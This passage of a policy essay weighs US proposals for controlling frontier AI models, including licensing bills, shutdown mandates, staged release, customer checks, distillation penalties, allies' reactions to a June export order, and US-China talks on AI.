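Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations to do the testing.

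The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It is still a discussion draft, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. The commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately after the act passed, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. AISI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, so a model as strong as today's best could be free to download long before those measures began.

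None of the three proposals seems to focus on who the customers are. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and the emergency power, but no rule on sales to foreigners or armed forces. Hashim and colleagues don't mention such a rule in any of the three either. These are summaries, so the bills could still contain a narrower provision. But the power all three share is to block a model, which would keep it from American hospitals as well as foreign armies.

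The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would have required developers to report unauthorised access to model weights even if it had caused no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The largest developers would also have had to tell the Commerce Department who owned them. This would expose hidden foreign owners of the developers, but not of their customers.

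That version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A fixed number like this has the same weakness as the old limits on computers. The bill also required developers to manage catastrophic risks, which had to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Among the kinds of incident covered, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) first lists help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. The guidance software that the cell in Yemen wrote with Claude was for an ordinary missile, so it doesn't fit that description.

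Other proposals concern the power to switch a model off or block its release. Democratic Representative Ted Lieu and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require a guaranteed way to shut down advanced models. *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, presents it as a response to the June episode, when the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill would spare the government from arguing over what counts as an export, but a shutdown is even less selective than the June order was. It also can't disable stolen or downloaded copies.

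Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas the three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

The companies have asked for some of these controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI wanted compulsory testing before release, independent assessment and incident reporting. Amodei wrote in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable. But a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which Politico published in October, was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according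 to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Hashim argues that the bill could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

A power to block releases depends on how well the models are tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to that suggestion.

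Saxena (2026) noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of these eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues report that Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help the reintroduced bills, since most of the sponsors are Democrats.

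### Staged release at the government's request

The Trump administration already delays some releases without a licensing law. It had considered a compulsory system like the one for new medicines, according to LawAI, a research institute. But the executive order President Trump signed in June expressly ruled out compulsory licences and set up a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' cyber abilities. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a government review of up to 30 days.

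On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations vetted by the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis company RANE, reports that OpenAI did not want such vetting to become normal practice in the long run. The administration had placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had reason to take a government request seriously.

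Officials reportedly finished a framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) points out that it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. An allied army that plans to build on an American model therefore can't tell whether it will get the next version.

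Open-weight models fall outside the review. *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site クラウド Watch, calls this a strange place to draw the line. Developers must wait while officials review closed models, which can be withdrawn after release, but they can publish open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn, without any review. The exemption does little harm while open models trail closed ones, but if an open model took the lead in cyber abilities, the review would not cover the most capable model.

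According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the current practice into law. That would at least give developers rules they could read and challenge.

### Checks on customers and their owners

Congress has paid less attention to some of the most direct ideas for keeping models from rival armies. The first is to require providers to check who their customers are. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it left office without finalizing the rule. A similar rule for model providers would require all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitors to run the checks those two companies already run for their riskiest products.

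A bill described by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, would require the National Science Foundation to verify that only eligible American organisations use publicly funded computing, and to keep out anyone working for listed adversary nations. This is easier than checking a commercial model's customers, because the foundation decides who gets to use the computers and loses no revenue by refusing.

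A ban based on ownership would go further by forbidding sales to Chinese-controlled companies wherever they are. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has recommended such a ban for the most advanced models, but his proposal is not a pending bill. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a similar ban. BIS already applies an ownership test to chips, so officials could use a definition that exporters already know. They would still need legal authority over API access, and the June order left in doubt whether they have it.

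A law would also bind Anthropic's competitors. When Anthropic turns away a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore, OpenAI or Google can take the business. If all three had to refuse, the subsidiary would be left with non-American models and resellers. That would be an inconvenience for Alibaba, which makes some of the best open models itself, but it would matter more for a company that only uses AI and has built its products on GPT.

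### Penalties for distillation

In July, Schiff and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill against distillation with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let AI companies share information about distillation attacks and coordinate their responses. It also includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour, which matter because competitors who share information about customers could easily divide up the market.

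Sharing information between AI companies addresses a real weakness, since a distiller who spreads requests over several companies looks ordinary to each of them. But it does not punish the distiller. A fine deters copying only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of being fined, exceeds the gain. If copying a model saves a company $50 million and the company has a one in ten chance of being fined, the fine would have to be more than $500 million. The government would also have to be able to collect it, which is unlikely if the company keeps its assets in China.

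The government could instead add distillers to BIS's Entity List, which needs no new law. But Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, and Anthropic still attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to it in the summer of 2026. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips, but the distillers Anthropic describes often used false names. Penalties would probably work better against companies that could lose business abroad, such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services in many countries.

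### Separate military models

Khlaaf and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments examine whether armies could have models not built on commercial ones. The United States has not adopted this recommendation, and the Pentagon is moving in the opposite direction by demanding the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. A separate model would make the army's own system harder for an enemy to study, but the enemy could still buy the commercial one.

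### How the proposals compare

A rival can get a capability through lawful sale, copying, theft or publication. The table shows what each proposal would do about these routes.

| Proposal | Sale | Copying | Theft | Publication | Cost to allies and ordinary users | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory customer checks | Stops buyers who fail | Makes mass accounts costly | None | None | Paperwork, delays and lost privacy | Reliable identity and company records; checks by resellers |
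| Ban by ownership | Stops Chinese-controlled buyers | Stops only open accounts | None | None | Harmless subsidiaries lose service | Tracing owners through every holding company |
| Licences for the strongest models | Lets officials refuse a release or set conditions | Postpones it | Helps only if a licence requires good security | Works only if open models need one | Delays; possible sudden refusals | Expert testers for every release |
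| Penalties for distillation | None | Deters firms with assets abroad | None | None | Low, unless providers accuse honest customers | Proof of who was behind the accounts |
| Delayed or staged release | Postpones it | Postpones it | May make theft more tempting | Postpones it if open models are covered | Smaller firms and foreigners wait longest | A fair way to choose the first users |
| Separate military models | None for public models | Protects only the military model | Military model remains a target | None | Little for users, a lot for taxpayers | Money, data and trusted staff |

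Staged release could make theft more tempting because the weights already exist while the public waits. A rival has little reason to risk a break-in if it can buy access in a month, but more if it expects to wait a year or be refused. A developer that holds back a model therefore needs better security than one that sells it at once.

Staged release also helps only if trusted defenders get the model early and use the delay to make repairs. If a government holds a model back from everyone for 30 days, attackers and defenders both get it a month later, and defenders gain no head start.

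The entry for licences and publication matters most, because a licensing rule that exempts open models gives developers a reason to publish their models. But a rule that included open models would apply only to developers within reach of American law, so Moonshot could still publish its next Kimi model in Beijing. Regulators had the same problem with satellite pictures once Airbus sold sharper ones, and it is worse with AI because Chinese developers already publish the best open models.

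None of the six proposals would prevent model theft by itself. A licence could require a developer to meet one of the higher levels on RAND's security scale before training a model of a given strength. Unlike most of these controls, this would place a large burden on the developer and very little on its customers.

### The case against tighter control

Critics of tighter control argue that buyers who cannot rely on American models will use others. RANE warns that the limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win foreign sales. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI, and proposes a "safe harbor" that would legally protect American developers who publish weights under set conditions.

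Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese models for their price and flexibility while American models were freely on sale, so American controls did not cause the popularity of Chinese models. Restrictions could speed up the shift to Chinese models, especially among foreign governments, but lifting them would not make American models cheaper.

Much of the industry also opposes limits on open models. In July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions the Trump administration had considered. OpenAI and Google signed it days after it came out, while Anthropic did not (Masnick, 2026). Anthropic said it did not want a ban, but Masnick argued on the website Techdirt that its preferred rules would forbid everything that makes open models useful. Each company's position matches its business, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic has never released an open one.

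An army may also suffer if regulation leaves fewer suppliers. CSIS draws a comparison with the "Last Supper" of 1993, a dinner at which Pentagon officials told defence executives to expect mergers. It warns that rules that speed up consolidation could threaten the supply of AI to future defence programmes. A company like Anthropic can afford a department to handle licences, but a start-up like Reflection might not be able to. The Pentagon, which has just learned the risks of depending on one model, would then have fewer alternatives.

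### How allies reacted to the June order

The June order gave foreign buyers a concrete reason to worry. It came ten days after Anthropic added foreign organisations to Project Glasswing, and those partners waited longer than American ones to regain access to Mythos 5.

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments doubted they could depend on American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He pointed out that the administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off close allies, many of which already relied on Mythos to find flaws in their systems.

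The order also undermined the administration's programme for exporting AI. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the order strengthened existing ambitions for "AI sovereignty", governments' wish for AI that no foreign power can switch off. Those who favour selling AI widely assume that customers' dependence gives Washington influence. A cut-off reduces that influence, because every other customer sees it and starts looking for a second supplier.

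It is harder to tell how much damage the order did. Doubts are easy to express, and the order lasted only 18 days. A government that wanted to replace American models would have to choose between Chinese models, which raise their own concerns, and weaker domestic ones. The best evidence would be contracts that governments cancelled or signed with other providers because of the order, and none of these accounts includes one.

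The uncertainty about American policy probably does more harm than the 18 days did. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that unpredictable American policy hinders international cooperation on AI. Allies could at least plan around a published rule, even one that denied some models to some countries.

### Can safety arguments become a means of coercion?

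Another objection is that a government can use warnings about dangerous AI to punish a company it dislikes. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, makes this argument about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Frontier companies spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and calling for similar controls. If the comparison is right, an elected government has a better claim than a private company to control the technology. The companies expected to be the guardians of AI, but the government accepted that it was dangerous and rejected them for the role.

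The institution adds that the nuclear comparison was always partly a way to keep out competitors, since strict rules suit companies that can already meet them. That may be true, but the dangers could still be real even if the comparison serves the interests of those who make it. The espionage cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 and 2026 are some evidence of these dangers, although that evidence also comes from Anthropic.

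The June order shows more clearly how a safety power can go wrong. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the order began with a warning from an Amazon researcher, which the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed to officials. Amazon both sells Anthropic's models and develops its own. A government that acts in secret on a warning from another AI company can't easily prove that it acted fairly, even if the warning was accurate and disinterested.

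Rozenshtein compares the order with Amodei's essay from the same month. Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic instead received a letter without published standards, from a government that had already blacklisted it. A law could reduce the risk of favoritism and arbitrary decisions by setting the test in advance, assigning the assessment to someone outside politics and letting a developer appeal quickly. Jacobs's office promises "due process" under the SAFE AI Act. The emergency power is most open to abuse because officials would use it before anyone had time to check their reasons.

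Reddie notes that rules that leave control to the companies create a problem by making them gatekeepers of strategically important technology, who have to judge the intentions of customers whose business they are competing for. He favours combining several imperfect controls, including safeguards, monitoring, vetting and government oversight, over searching for a single perfect one.

### What is a lead of a few months worth?

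Even a short lead over open models can matter in cyber operations, because the results of work done during that lead can outlast it by a long time. This is the best reply to the objection that all these controls achieve very little if open models are only months behind.

Anthropic's researchers estimate that the defenders who got Mythos Preview had about five months before a free model offered similar abilities. As a hypothetical example, if the defenders found 2,000 flaws a month, they would have found 10,000 in that time. If the free model had arrived after two months, attackers could have started looking while 6,000 of those flaws were still unknown to the defenders.

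This overstates the benefit. After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, and every hospital and power company that uses the software has to install it, which can take longer than five months. Attackers can also study a published fix to learn what flaw it repaired. The lead is therefore most useful to organisations that can update their systems quickly.

A short lead has lasting value for attackers too. An intelligence service with two months of exclusive access to a model could break into a rival's networks and leave hidden ways back in that would still work after the rival got the same model. This is a reason to keep such a model from hostile states even briefly. It also gives allies a reason to resent being cut off, since they lose the time they need to protect themselves.

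The argument is much weaker outside cyber operations. An army that gets a better model for summarising reports in June has an advantage over one that gets it in November, but that advantage mostly disappears once both have it. Controls designed for cyber abilities would therefore be hard to justify for ordinary staff work.

### Agreements between states

No American law can bind Moonshot or the Chinese army, so some controls would need China's agreement. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). If AI agents from one country broke into computers in the other, such a channel could help the two governments find out whether it was an accident before they responded.

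Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

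Nothing made public from either meeting deals with the sale of general-purpose models. A promise to keep humans involved limits how an army uses a model, regardless of how the army obtained it. Such a promise would also be hard to verify, because an outsider can't see whether an officer considered a recommendation or approved it without thinking. An agreement on sales looks unlikely while Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models and Beijing accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly.

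The United Nations' broader forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, was due to meet for the first time in July. Chatham House says global governance would need measures such as information-sharing, technical "kill switches" and emergency channels, which it considers impossible without the United States and its AI companies.

The Geneva process covers only autonomous weapons. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference agreed to start developing international rules for them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

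The Geneva talks cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, not chatbots or coding assistants. Russian developers, for example, used Claude to write software for a drone swarm. Rules on autonomous weapons could forbid an army to use the finished swarm, but they would not stop a company from selling the developers a coding assistant or require it to ask what the code was for.
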